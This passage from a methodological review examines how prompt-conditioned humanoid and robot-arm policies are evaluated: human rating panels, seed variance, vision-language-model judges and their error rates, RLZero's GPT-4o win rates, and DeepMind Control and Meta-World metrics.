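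In these two cases, and in that of the walking dog, the competing video was poor. Only four of 25 people thought VLM-RM's dog was standing at all, ViCLIP's humanoid walked sideways, and ViCLIP's dog never walked. A preference for TADPoLe over these videos is good evidence that it did better, but weak evidence that its motion looks natural. Even so, six of 25 people found ViCLIP's motionless dog more natural than the one Video-TADPoLe had trained to walk.

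The prompt may also have influenced participants' choices. Someone who sees one dog standing and another not standing may well call the first more natural because it did what the prompt asked. Researchers who study computer-generated gestures have met the same problem and try to separate judgements of naturalness from judgements of fit. *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026) had viewers judge human-likeness with the sound off, so that the fit between gesture and speech could not affect their answers. It tested that fit in a separate condition with the sound on. In *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026), one system pointed at objects more accurately than recorded human motion did, yet viewers did not rate it more natural. For a kneeling humanoid, the equivalent of muting the sound would be to have viewers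 judge naturalness without seeing the prompt, preferably viewers who had not already judged the fit.

### Twenty-five raters and one training run

All these p-values treat the videos as fixed, so they help to show only whether the public would prefer this TADPoLe video to that VLM-RM video. Luo and colleagues' claim is about the two rewards, and the p-values don't account for the different videos that other training runs with the same rewards would have produced.

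A group at the Toyota Research Institute separates the two kinds of chance in a formula. The TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, writes the probability that a training method succeeds as

$$p(\text{success}\mid\text{dataset})=\int p_{\text{eval}}(\text{success}\mid w)\;p_{\text{train}}(w\mid\text{dataset})\,dw$$

where $w$ stands for the weights of one trained policy. Testing a policy more thoroughly gives a better estimate of $p_{\text{eval}}$ for that policy. It says nothing about $p_{\text{train}}$, the range of policies that training might have produced. The team admits that its own confidence intervals leave out this part, because training enough policies would have been very expensive.

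The same reasoning applies to votes. Suppose a study trains $m$ policies with one reward, shows one video from each, and collects $n$ votes per video. The variance of the estimated approval rate is then roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2}{mn}$$

where $\tau^2$ describes how much approval varies from one training run to the next and $\sigma^2$ how much single votes vary within a video. Adding raters reduces only the last term. With $m=1$, the whole of $\tau^2$ remains, however large the panel.

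In a hypothetical example, half of a method's runs end in a kneel that 80% of people would accept, and the other half end in a slump that 20% would accept. True approval of the method is 50%. One video and 25 raters estimate it with a standard error of 31 percentage points, and 2,500 raters only reduce that to 30. Five runs with five votes each, also 25 votes in total, reduce it to 16. The consequence is worse when a study compares two methods that both behave this way. Half of all studies with one run per method would compare a kneel with a slump, and the panel would report a decisive difference between identical methods.

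We don't know how much TADPoLe's kneeling varies between runs. On the prompt "a person standing", five seeds gave nearly the same return, averaging 254 with a standard deviation of 9. On a task where a robot arm has to open a door, ten seeds averaged 40% success with a standard deviation of 49 points, which is what four perfect runs and six complete failures would give. One video represents the method well if kneeling varies as little as standing, but if it varies as much as opening the door, what the video shows depends mostly on chance.

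A rough test that allows for this treats each prompt as a single observation, because each had its own trained policies. TADPoLe won the naturalness vote on all six prompts, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.03. For the four poses alone, where TADPoLe was compared with VLM-RM, the p-value is 0.125 for both naturalness and text alignment. The votes lean towards TADPoLe, but the evidence is much weaker than one might expect from 25 raters, and it depends on prompts that the researchers chose themselves.

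### One rater and a hundred rollouts

Rocamonde and colleagues focused on collecting many rollouts rather than many raters, as Luo and colleagues had done. The 100 rated rollouts per task in Rocamonde's study give a precise estimate of how one policy behaves. If all 100 succeed, the policy's true success rate is very probably above 96%, and the 64% success rate for hands on hips implies a true rate between about 54% and 73%.

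Those ranges account only for chance within a single policy. Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP reward to pick that policy from about 300 saved versions per task. This is legitimate because a user without a ground truth could do the same, but Luo and colleagues used the last checkpoint. The 100% figure also doesn't measure whether a second rater would agree. Rocamonde and colleagues call the protocol "very basic" and possibly biased.

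They also used human ratings for other comparisons, and some of those differences are too large to be explained by one person's leniency. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the kneeling policy succeeded in 36% of rollouts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera angled slightly downwards raised it to 100%. Kneeling also succeeded in 100% of rollouts with the largest CLIP model as the reward, but in 0% with any of three smaller ones. These runs used two seeds per model.

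Human evaluation takes a good deal of time, even with a single rater. Rocamonde and colleagues tested whether their optional baseline correction would improve the three poses that the agent had failed to learn perfectly from CLIP rewards. They rated a few settings, saw no improvement, and wrote that the cost of human evaluation ruled out a more thorough study.

### The same poses at 100% and at 48%

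Rocamonde and colleagues report success rates of 100% for kneeling, the lotus position and the splits, while the crowd gave Luo and colleagues' version of VLM-RM 48%, 52% and 64%. Both sets of figures can be correct because the first measures the share of rollouts a rater accepted and the second measures the share of the crowd that accepted a single video. If a policy kneels in the same slightly odd way every time, a rater who accepts that pose will pass 100 rollouts out of 100, while a crowd in which half accept it will give the video about 50%.

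A good deal else differed as well.

| | Rocamonde and colleagues | Luo and colleagues, for VLM-RM |
|---|---|---|
| What the percentage counts | Rollouts that passed | People who said yes |
| Who judged | One co-author | 25 untrained participants |
| Criterion | A written rule, met for about half the rollout | Each person's own idea of a match |
| Videos per prompt | 100, all from one policy | One |
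| Prompt for kneeling | "a humanoid robot kneeling" | "a person kneeling" |
| Simulated scene | MuJoCo's Humanoid-v4, realistic textures, fixed camera | *dm_control* humanoid, green grass, blue sky |
| Learning algorithm | SAC, 10 million steps | TD-MPC, 2 million steps |
| Length of a rollout | 100 steps | 300 steps |
| Policy shown | Highest CLIP reward over four seeds | Last checkpoint |

Model size doesn't explain the difference, because both groups used the same size of CLIP model, the largest that Rocamonde and colleagues tried. A stricter criterion can't explain it either, at least for kneeling, because the two-knee rule should have lowered Rocamonde and colleagues' figure relative to the crowd's.

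The two studies differ in several other ways that could each matter, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. Changing only the textures and camera moved Rocamonde and colleagues' kneeling result by 64 points, more than the 52-point gap between the studies. Luo and colleagues' scene has different textures again, and nobody has measured how well CLIP works on it. Their agents also trained for a fifth as many steps, with a different algorithm. A co-author may also be a more forgiving judge than a stranger. The published numbers don't show how much each of these causes contributed to the gap, and the differences between the two implementations need a separate comparison.

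An inexpensive way to help explain the gap would be to show Rocamonde and colleagues' published videos to a new panel and ask Luo and colleagues' question. If nearly everyone said yes, the policies must differ. If about half did, most of the gap would come from differences in the judges and the rule they applied.

The gap means that the cross beside VLM-RM for kneeling describes the CLIP reward in only one set-up. In another, the same kind of reward produced a policy that met a stricter definition of kneeling every time. The gap alone does not make Luo and colleagues' comparison unfair, since TADPoLe and VLM-RM were tested with the same body, scene, algorithm and raters.

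### Spending the same 400 votes better

Luo and colleagues collected 400 alignment votes on the poses, with 25 people each voting on 16 videos. A repeat of the study could get a much better answer from the same number of votes by training five policies for each method and prompt and collecting five votes on each of the 80 resulting videos. This would mean training 80 policies instead of 16, which is presumably why studies train few policies and collect many votes on each.

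Five seeds per method is about the minimum for a firm conclusion on a single prompt. Even if every run of one method scores higher than every run of the other, a permutation test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10 with three seeds each, 0.03 with four and 0.008 with five. The analysis has to count runs, not votes, or the extra seeds are wasted. In robotics, *Mulligan* (2026) computes its simulation intervals across five training seeds. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) applies the same logic to repeated trials on real robots. Its 420 trials were grouped into 28 blocks, each with one instruction and one layout of objects. It resamples these blocks to compute intervals and compares the policies block by block in its significance test.

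Studies of generated gestures usually sample clips instead. *Motion-Omni* (2026) used 25 clips for each comparison and *RoboGesture* (2026) used 20 per baseline. Sampling clips makes sense for a single model that produces a new motion for every input. A policy trained on "a person kneeling" has only one input, and Luo and colleagues also fixed the body's starting pose, so the training run is the main thing left to vary.

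Blinding is easy for videos but harder for real robots, because the person running the test often built one of the systems. The TRI team did not tell its evaluators which policy was running, shuffled the order, and tested every policy from the same starting arrangement before moving on to the next arrangement. *Mulligan* shuffled the starting states for all policies into one list and ran the policies under anonymous labels. For prompt-trained humanoids, the equivalent is to hide the method, shuffle the videos, and randomise which one appears on the left, as *Motion-Omni* did. Luo and colleagues do not say whether they shuffled anything, but they had the same people judge every method, as did *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026). This prevents a lenient group of raters from inflating the scores of only one method.

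Human ratings need checking too. Wan, Yue and colleagues surveyed about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour in *No Free Checker* (2026) and found that studies report a model's agreement with the human reference far more often than the error rate of that reference. They recommend publishing the agreement between two annotators and the number of independent rollouts behind every success rate. The TRI team had separate people recheck about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-world rollouts. The recheck differed from the original on 2.3% of success verdicts and 6.3% of all the yes-or-no questions. *EndoRSI* (2026) reports a kappa of 1.00 between the live record and an outside evaluator over 546 trials of a surgical robot. Agreement that high is unlikely for kneeling, because people disagree about what the word means. But if a second rater had applied Rocamonde and colleagues' written rule to even 20 rollouts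 per task, readers would know whether the rule settles the disputed cases.

Some controls would help readers interpret a percentage. In the GENEA challenges, a series of shared evaluations of generated gestures, viewers judge motion with its own speech and with speech from another clip. According to *Reality Check* (2026), many systems with highly natural motion score near chance on this test. Pairing videos with mismatched prompts would serve the same purpose, but Luo and colleagues' hand-position test lacked this control. Including a recording of a human kneeling would show how high a naturalness score can go. *Reality Check* also warns that a virtual body's appearance can bias judgements of its motion, so every method, and the recorded motion, should use the same body and rendering.

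Yes-or-no votes and preferences are both worth collecting. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, had evaluators at seven universities run two anonymous policies one after the other, give each a progress score from 0 to 100, and say which they preferred. Evaluators regularly gave both policies the same score and still had a clear preference, for example because one moved more confidently. The standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a strength $\theta$ and sets

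$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, an 84% preference corresponds to a difference in strength of 1.66, and a 62.5% preference to 0.51. The model can place many methods on one scale even if some pairs are never compared directly. Luo and colleagues compared TADPoLe's naturalness with only one rival per prompt, so LIV, whose splits most people accepted, was left out. Atreya and colleagues ranked seven policies well after about 100 comparisons, although they had to extend the model to allow for tasks of different difficulty. Their policies were already trained, whereas a study that ranks rewards should use a new pair of training runs for each comparison.

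Finally, researchers should publish the individual votes and all the videos. *Mulligan* releases a video of every episode behind its comparisons, with the outcomes. If Luo and colleagues had released each participant's answers, the paired test on kneeling would have an exact result instead of a lower limit of 0.125. Shared records also make separate studies comparable. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (2024) reviewed 24 papers on gesture generation and found that their results could not be compared directly. In response, Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2025) introduced a common benchmark and a public database of votes in *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*. They later tested a new model under the same conditions as the earlier ones, and the database grew from 16,000 to 20,000 votes, according to the paper's supplement.

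## Vision-language models as judges of behaviour

A vision-language model can judge whether a rollout matches its prompt, a task Luo and colleagues gave to 25 people. Each verdict costs so little that researchers can have the model judge every rollout from every seed, which few can afford with human judges. However, it is hard to know how often the model's verdicts are right.

### From a rollout to a verdict

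The evaluator first picks frames, because processing a rollout of several hundred images takes a lot of compute. The evaluator then sends the frames to the model in order, with the prompt and judging instructions. In *OSCAR*, Wu and Gao (2026) used GPT-5 in place of human raters to judge robot arms, giving it the task instruction and 32 evenly spaced frames. They allowed a verdict of success "only if the task is fully completed as described". GPT-5 returned a 0 or a 1, a progress score from 0 to 100, and a one-sentence reason.

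*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level grading rubric. A grade of 1 means the final state shows no relevant change, 4 means a single minor requirement is missing, and 5 means every requirement is met. A judge can also compare two rollouts and choose the one that fits the prompt better.

The choice of frames limits what any judge can detect. Thirty-two frames from a 300-step rollout is about one every ten steps. If a humanoid's stride repeated every ten steps, each frame would show nearly the same pose, and walking on the spot would look like standing still. Other studies send fewer frames. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge 16, *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) gives 12 to GPT-5.4, and *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) uses 10, plus the final frames from any additional cameras. The last frames may show whether a drawer is open,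 but they can't show whether a humanoid stayed kneeling for half the rollout, as Rocamonde and colleagues' criterion requires.

The output format matters too. A model that answers "yes" or "no" assigns a probability to each word before it answers, and an evaluator can read that probability and set a threshold $\alpha$:

$$\text{success}\iff P(\text{"yes"}\mid\text{video},\text{instruction})>\alpha$$

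Guo and colleagues used a judge to pick out successful robot-arm trajectories as training data. They labelled 40 trajectories by hand and found that, with plain yes-or-no answers, the judge accepted 8 of the 18 failures and rejected 7 of the 22 successes. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.8 substantially reduced the number of accepted failures. This suited their purpose because training on failures teaches the policy to fail, which is worse than losing some successful trajectories.

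The plain answers would have been good enough for estimating a success rate. They gave 23 successes when the true number was 22, because false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out. A stricter threshold would probably have pushed the estimate well below the truth. The best threshold for filtering data may therefore be a poor one for reporting results, and if a study reports only the thresholded rate, readers can't see how the choice of threshold affected it.

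A graded verdict can work better as a reward than a yes or no. Lee and colleagues trained models to predict either success or progress from video of three simulated robot-arm tasks, then trained policies on the predictions. Policies trained on predicted progress did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's own reward, while those trained on predicted success did significantly worse.

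### How RLZero works

Sikchi and colleagues' RLZero relies on a vision-language judge for its main result. The method starts with an agent that has already explored its simulated world without any task, then turns a prompt into a policy in three steps, without training on a reward for each prompt.

First, a video model generates a short clip of the agent's body doing what the prompt describes, a step Sikchi and colleagues call imagining. The generated frames may be blurry or physically impossible, so the second step replaces each one with the most similar frame from the exploration data. SigLIP, a contrastive model like CLIP, measures the similarity over stacks of about three frames, since a single image does not show speed. Each exploration frame comes with the simulator state that produced it, so the matched frames give a sequence of states.

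The third step finds a policy that visits those states. It uses a network that maps each state $s$ to a vector of features $\varphi(s)$ and holds a whole family of policies, one for every vector $z$. The network learns in advance, from the exploration data alone, to make the policy for $z$ close to optimal for the reward $\varphi(s)\cdot z$. Let $\rho^E(s)$ be how often the state occurs in the imagined clip and $\rho(s)$ how often it occurs in the exploration data. A reward of $\rho^E(s)/\rho(s)$ favours states that are typical of the clip, and the corresponding $z$ is

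$$z=\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}\!\left[\frac{\rho^E(s)}{\rho(s)}\,\varphi(s)\right]=\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho^E}\left[\varphi(s)\right]$$

The calculation is essentially an average of the features of the states in the clip. It takes about 25 seconds per prompt, most of it spent searching for matching frames. GenRL, an earlier method that trains a policy to match a generated video, takes three to five hours.

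Sikchi and colleagues argue that imitation avoids the hacking that affects vision-language rewards, because only one behaviour matches the clip. But the clip itself may be wrong, as in the failed clips they show for prompts such as "kick". They also show mismatches in the second step, where SigLIP confused a two-legged walker's head with its legs, which look almost identical. An evaluation therefore has to compare the final behaviour with the prompt, not the clip.

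### What the 83.2% measures

Sikchi and colleagues wrote 25 prompts for four simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged body, a cheetah and a stick figure) and ran each method with five seeds. GPT-4o received the prompt, a video from the method and a video from a base policy, wrote a sentence comparing the videos, and chose one. The base policy was trained with a contrastive reward, the SigLIP similarity between frames and prompt. The learning algorithm, TD3, used only the recorded exploration data. The table lists IQL, which can also learn from recorded data, among the alternatives.

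| Method | Preferred to the base policy | Win rate | Imitation return | Video-text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLZero | 104 of 125 | 83.2% | 295.1 | 0.933 |
| GenRL | 96 of 125 | 76.8% | 246.5 | not reported |
| IQL, image-language reward | 64 of 125 | 51.2% | 149.0 | 0.926 |
| IQL, video-language reward | 56 of 125 | 44.8% | 118.8 | 0.936 |
| TD3, video-language reward | 50 of 125 | 40.0% | 87.8 | 0.927 |
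| TD3, image-language reward (base) | | | 114.5 | 0.908 |

The 51.2% result comes from comparing two learning algorithms trained on the same reward. It is a useful check on the procedure because the result should be near 50% if the algorithms are equally good. The results for RLZero and GenRL are both far above 50%, and chance can't explain their lead over the base policy.

RLZero's lead over GenRL is much less certain. GPT-4o never compared the two directly, and RLZero won only 8 more of its 125 comparisons than GenRL did. RLZero won more often than GenRL on ten prompts and less often on six, and they tied on nine. A sign test on the sixteen untied prompts gives a two-sided p-value of 0.45. GenRL scored five out of five on ten prompts and RLZero did so on twelve, so for many prompts the base policy is too weak to show which method is better.

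A policy can also win without doing what the prompt asked, because GPT-4o had to choose A or B even if both videos were failures. Luo and colleagues' participants likewise had to choose the more natural of two videos. The 83.2% is the share of comparisons in which RLZero looked better than a particular base policy, so it would fall against a stronger base policy even if RLZero's behaviour stayed the same.

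Sikchi and colleagues randomised which video came first so that a preference for one position would not favour one method. They did not compare GPT-4o's choices with people's, but cite an earlier vision-language benchmark in which such models' judgements correlated with human ones by up to 79.3%. That correlation is weak evidence that GPT-4o can tell a good lunge by a stick figure from a bad one.

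GPT-4o also received only the first part of each rollout. Sikchi and colleagues describe taking every eighth frame and keeping the first 64, which would cover 512 of the 1,000 steps, but they calculate the covered length using 32 frames, which gives 256 steps. Either way, a walker's fall at step 600 would not have affected GPT-4o's judgement.

The imitation returns, shown in brackets beside the win rates in the paper, measure how closely a policy's states match the imagined clip, using the same ratio $\rho^E/\rho$ that RLZero is built to maximise. A high return shows that the imitation step worked. But a policy that faithfully copies a clip of the wrong behaviour also gets a high return, so the returns can't confirm that the behaviour matches the prompt.

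In another experiment, Sikchi and colleagues skipped the imagined clip and gave RLZero 17 videos to imitate, some from YouTube and some from video generators. GPT-4o compared the results with the original videos instead of a prompt. It preferred RLZero to an imitation-learning baseline in 40 of 50 comparisons for the stick figure and all 35 for a three-dimensional humanoid. A reference video leaves the judge less to interpret than a phrase such as "do lunges".

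### How often judges agree with people

Wu and Gao checked their judge, GPT-5, against human labels on 100 clips of real robot arms, half of them successes. GPT-5 agreed with the label on 78 clips. It correctly identified 45 of the 50 failures (a specificity of 0.90) and 33 of the 50 successes (a recall of 0.66). With only 50 successes, the true recall could plausibly lie between 0.52 and 0.78.

Wu and Gao conclude that the judge under-reports success, but this depends on how good the policy is. If a policy truly succeeds with probability $p$, the judge will report a rate of about

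$$q=0.66\,p+0.10\,(1-p)=0.10+0.56\,p$$

A policy that succeeds in 90% of rollouts would appear to succeed in 60%, while one that succeeds in 10% would appear to succeed in 16%. The judge over-reports success when the true rate is below about 23%. Differences between policies also shrink: true rates of 50% and 70% would appear as 38% and 49%. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula to recover the true rate $p$, if those error rates are the same for every policy.

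Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) report closer agreement in *GigaWorld-1*. They fine-tuned a Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion parameters to score generated videos of robots from 0 to 3. A score of 2 or 3 means that the generated rollout ended as the real one did, and a 0 or 1 means that it ended differently. Visual quality separates a 2 from a 3. Over more than 5,000 videos, the model matched the human score exactly 87.8% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.76. It was within one level on 99.2% of videos, but a one-level error between 1 and 2 gets the outcome wrong. The scale measures fidelity to a real rollout, so an accurate video of a failure can receive a high score.

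Fine-tuned judges often do worse on material unlike their training data. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 robot-arm attempts collected from 14 public sources. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. All five models built to detect robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. One of the five detected every failure in a source that contained only failures, but scored 0.51 overall because it labelled almost every attempt a failure.

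| Judge | Rollouts and labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, tested by Wu and Gao | 100 real clips, human labels | Balanced accuracy 0.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with plain answers, tested by Guo and colleagues | 40 trajectories, human labels | Balanced accuracy 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, tested by Ma and colleagues | Over 5,000 generated videos, human scores from 0 to 3 | 87.8% exact, rank correlation 0.76 |
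| Gemini 3 Flash, best of 13 tested by Navasardyan and colleagues | 2,197 attempts, labels from the original sources | Balanced accuracy 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, tested by Navasardyan and colleagues | The same 2,197 attempts | Balanced accuracy 0.69 |
| RoboJev-27B, tested by Chen | 268 new episodes on a robot model it had trained on | Balanced accuracy 0.95 |

Navasardyan and colleagues point out that GPT-4o had reached 0.89 in an earlier study that used a single source of robot data. RoboJev's lead also shrinks on robots other than its own. On 459 episodes from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, Chen measured the probability that a model ranks a random success above a random failure. It was 0.890 for RoboJev and 0.900 for the model it started from, so the extra training did not help on these episodes.

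Lee and colleagues found the same unevenness when 22 models graded 2,831 robot episodes on the five-level rubric and their grades were compared with human-verified ones. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 of a level on average, but its error ranged from 0.28 on one dataset to 1.37 on another. Gemini 3 Pro was off by only 0.40 on a third dataset, where GPT-5 was off by 1.17, but it was off by 1.49 on a dataset in which the robot had to move objects without grasping them. Their own fine-tuned model had the lowest average error, 0.67, but it also graded episodes from some robots poorly. A low average error is therefore little assurance that a judge will grade a new robot or scene accurately.

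Navasardyan and colleagues' collection has no humanoids, and the other figures in the table also come from robots handling objects. These studies did not measure agreement with people on prompts about poses and gaits, which RLZero, TADPoLe and VLM-RM use. A result of around 0.77 on robot arms may be too low an estimate for whole-body poses, because they fill much of the frame, or too high, because people themselves disagree about what counts as kneeling.

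### Why some judges are lenient and others strict

Navasardyan and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B, the judge they examined most closely, tended to answer "success" when the frames left the outcome unclear. More reasoning didn't fix this, and wrong answers came with longer reasoning than right ones. Guo and colleagues found plain answers too optimistic, and the nut-assembly judge that Gumbsch and colleagues used as a reward reported success too early. But in Wu and Gao's test, 17 of GPT-5's 22 errors were successes that it rejected. GPT-5.4 was also strict in *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering*, where it judged generated videos against a written criterion for each task.

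The instructions may explain part of the difference. A judge asked whether the task is "fully completed" has reason to say no if the frame doesn't clearly show completion. If asked only whether the robot succeeded, the judge may accept a cup near a plate, particularly as it has already read a description of the cup on the plate in the instruction. The people who supply the labels also differ. Wu and Gao describe cases where a human evaluator gave credit for partial progress and GPT-5 recorded a failure.

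Poor video can also hide a success. GPT-5.4 matched the simulator's record on 81.6% of 256 original clips, but on only 64.5% and 66.4% of the versions that two video models generated. Some of the generated clips probably showed the wrong outcome, so judging errors probably don't explain the whole drop. None of these studies changed only the wording of the instructions while keeping the model and the frames fixed, which would be an easy way to find out how much the wording matters.

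*Reconstruction or Semantics?* (Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses two judges to evaluate a robot policy in generated video and reports a consensus success rate. Requiring two judges to agree makes the verdict stricter. If two judges had GPT-5's error rates from Wu and Gao's test and erred independently, they would agree in accepting only 1% of failures and 44% of successes.

### Contact, counting and limbs

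Judges do well when they can infer the outcome from which object moved, but badly when it depends on whether two objects touch. On assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of its hole, none of Navasardyan and colleagues' 13 judges exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60. The decisive evidence may occupy a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace.

Cropping the video helps a little. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash draw a box around the region needed to judge the outcome, then judge the cropped video. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797, with cropping correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. The gain was 11 points on one simulated source, but accuracy on the assembly tasks reached only 0.59.

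Ma and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning to rate entries in a video-model challenge. Its ratings for following instructions correlated strongly with the human scores (0.84), but its ratings of the same videos for physical interaction, which covered contact, friction and force, did not (−0.11).

Contact matters for poses too, since Rocamonde and colleagues' rule excludes kneeling in mid-air. From many camera angles, a knee resting on the floor looks almost the same as one held slightly above it, so a judge could accept a pose that the rule excludes.

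Other prompts depend on counting limbs. Sikchi and colleagues asked the four-legged body to walk on three legs and to balance on two, and GPT-4o preferred RLZero to the base policy in all ten comparisons. To confirm that RLZero followed the prompts, the judge would have had to count the feet that bore weight, but it could have reached the same preferences by noticing that one body moved more unusually than the other. A judge may also assume that a limb hidden behind the body is in its usual position. People could check whether RLZero followed the prompts by watching the ten pairs and counting the feet that bore weight.

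### When the judge cannot certify the result

In its simplest form, the independence condition is that a model that supplied the training reward should not also judge the trained policy. Training optimised the policy to score well with that model, so the model will tend to rate the behaviour highly whether or not it is right, and its judgement adds no evidence beyond the high reward.

A different model can also fail the condition if it makes the same mistakes as the reward. On Wu and Gao's clips, GPT-5 approved 66% of successes and 10% of failures, so its approval multiplied the odds that a rollout was a success by 0.66/0.10, or 6.6. Those were ordinary failures, but training favours whatever the reward scores highly, so the failures that remain after training are the ones the reward mistakes for successes. If the judge has similar weaknesses, it might approve 60% of them, and its approval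 would multiply the odds by only 1.1. A test on ordinary rollouts would not reveal this drop.

Sikchi and colleagues' similarity scores illustrate the risk. They used InternVideo2, a contrastive model for video and text, to compute the similarity between each final video and its prompt. Two of the alternatives to RLZero had been trained with InternVideo2 similarity as the reward. One of these, the IQL version, had the highest average similarity, 0.936 against 0.933 for RLZero. Yet GPT-4o preferred it to the base policy in fewer than half of comparisons. The margin over RLZero is tiny, but anyone choosing by similarity score would have picked the IQL version. Sikchi and colleagues warn that the score was often high for behaviour that differed greatly from the prompt.

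GPT-4o played no part in training any of the policies in the study. It is less clear whether it shares weaknesses with SigLIP or InternVideo2. Many open vision-language models use an image encoder trained contrastively, as CLIP's was, so a judge built on such an encoder may miss the same details as a CLIP reward.

An unreliable judge can still provide a useful reward if something else measures the result. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm using their fine-tuned model's judgements as the reward, then counted successes over 20 trials. On a pick-and-place task, the success rate rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when a human gave the reward. It rose only to 10% when the reward came from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google trained for robotics. Guo and colleagues also tested their policies on a real robot, using criteria such as whether a drawn circle closes. Success over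 five tasks rose from 46% to 87%, measured without the judge that had filtered the training data.

### What a second judge can add

Requiring a judge to be fully independent of a vision-language reward may be too strict. No vision-language model meets that condition, because all of them learn from overlapping collections of images and captions. Even two people who grew up with the same pictures of kneeling are not fully independent of each other. A second judge can still be useful if it is wrong infrequently enough on the cases where the reward was wrong, and this is possible without full independence.

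Navasardyan and colleagues measured how much the judges' errors overlapped. For each pair of judges, they divided the number of attempts that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. The average was 0.28, and the figure for the two strongest judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, was 0.27, so most errors were not shared. But two judges that each err independently on a quarter of attempts would have an overlap of only 0.14.

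If the judges' errors had been independent, a majority vote of the three strongest should have raised balanced accuracy from 0.76 to roughly 0.82. It reached only 0.78, and 0.55 on the assembly tasks, where all three had the same difficulty. A second judge therefore adds some evidence, but less than its accuracy would suggest, and hardly any where the images don't show what matters.

Giving the judge better information may help more than using another model on the same frames. The judge could receive a side view that the reward never used, a close-up of the knees, or a written rule for how many knees must touch the floor. A stronger model might also make better use of the same images, and GPT-4o is now an old choice. Whichever judge is used, people should label a separate sample of rollouts from the policies trained with each reward, because mistakes shared by the judge and the reward would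 appear there.

A judge with a known weakness can still give useful evidence in a comparison. If it shares CLIP's weaknesses, it will tend to overrate policies that learned to exploit a CLIP reward, so a higher rating for the CLIP-trained policy would be suspect. But if it rates the other policy higher, the shared weaknesses can't be the reason, because they favour the CLIP-trained policy.

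## Benchmark returns and success checks as stand-ins for intent

A task metric uses the simulator's record of positions and speeds, so a hidden limb or a bad camera angle can't distort it as it can distort a vision-language judge's verdict. But someone chose in advance which quantities to measure, usually for a purpose other than checking whether behaviour matches a prompt. Two common metrics in this literature are the return on DeepMind Control tasks and the success rate on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks.

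### What a return adds up

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) builds its rewards largely from one function, which returns 1 when a quantity lies within set bounds and can fall off smoothly outside them. Multiplying or averaging several such terms keeps the reward for each step between 0 and 1, so a standard rollout of 1,000 steps totals between 0 and 1,000. Luo and colleagues used 300 steps, so their maximum is 300.

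The humanoid's standing reward favours a high head, an upright torso and little effort, and walking and running add a term for speed. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, a version of the tasks for another simulator, that term is

$$r_{\text{speed}}=\min\left(\frac{\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}}{v^*},\;1\right)$$

where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the horizontal velocities of the body's centre of mass and $v^*$ is the target speed, 1 metre per second for walking.

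The formula does not specify a direction, so a humanoid that shuffles sideways at the target speed with its head up gets the full reward for speed and posture. Tassa and colleagues mention running backwards or sideways as possible solutions and say that this freedom helps exploration. Their aim was to compare learning algorithms, and any way of covering the ground serves that purpose. Most people would apply a stricter standard to "a person walking", which suggests legs that alternate and a body that faces where it is going.

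The reward terms for standing don't measure arm position, so a humanoid with its hands on its hips would get nearly the same return as one with its arms hanging down. For the prompt "a person standing with hands on hips", the standing return can therefore show only whether the humanoid is standing.

Because a return is a sum, it also doesn't show when the behaviour went wrong. A return of 150 out of 300 could come from a humanoid that walks perfectly for half the rollout and then collapses, or from one that walks moderately well throughout. A viewer would probably accept the moderate walk and might well reject the one that ends in a collapse.

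The starting pose also affects returns. Tassa and colleagues varied it so that an agent couldn't succeed by memorising one sequence of movements. Luo and colleagues fixed it because they wanted to study text-conditioned behaviour, not robustness. That is reasonable, but it makes their returns easier to achieve than those on the original tasks, separately from the effect of shorter rollouts.

### What counts as success on Meta-World

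Meta-World has 50 tasks in which a robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves things about on a table. *Meta-World* (2019) gives each task a success test as well as a reward, on the grounds that the size of the reward doesn't directly show how successful a policy is. The test typically compares the position $o$ of the relevant object with its goal $g$:

$$\text{success}\iff\|o-g\|\le\epsilon$$

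with a threshold $\epsilon$ that depends on the task.

Measuring success separately from reward turned out to matter. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), the benchmark's original rewards were all trimmed from a single function written for carrying an object past a wall, and on some tasks maximising the reward would never produce a policy that succeeded often. So even a reward written by experts with full access to the simulator can fail to produce the behaviour it was written for. The rewards have since changed several times, as *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, which is another reason to report success rates instead of returns.

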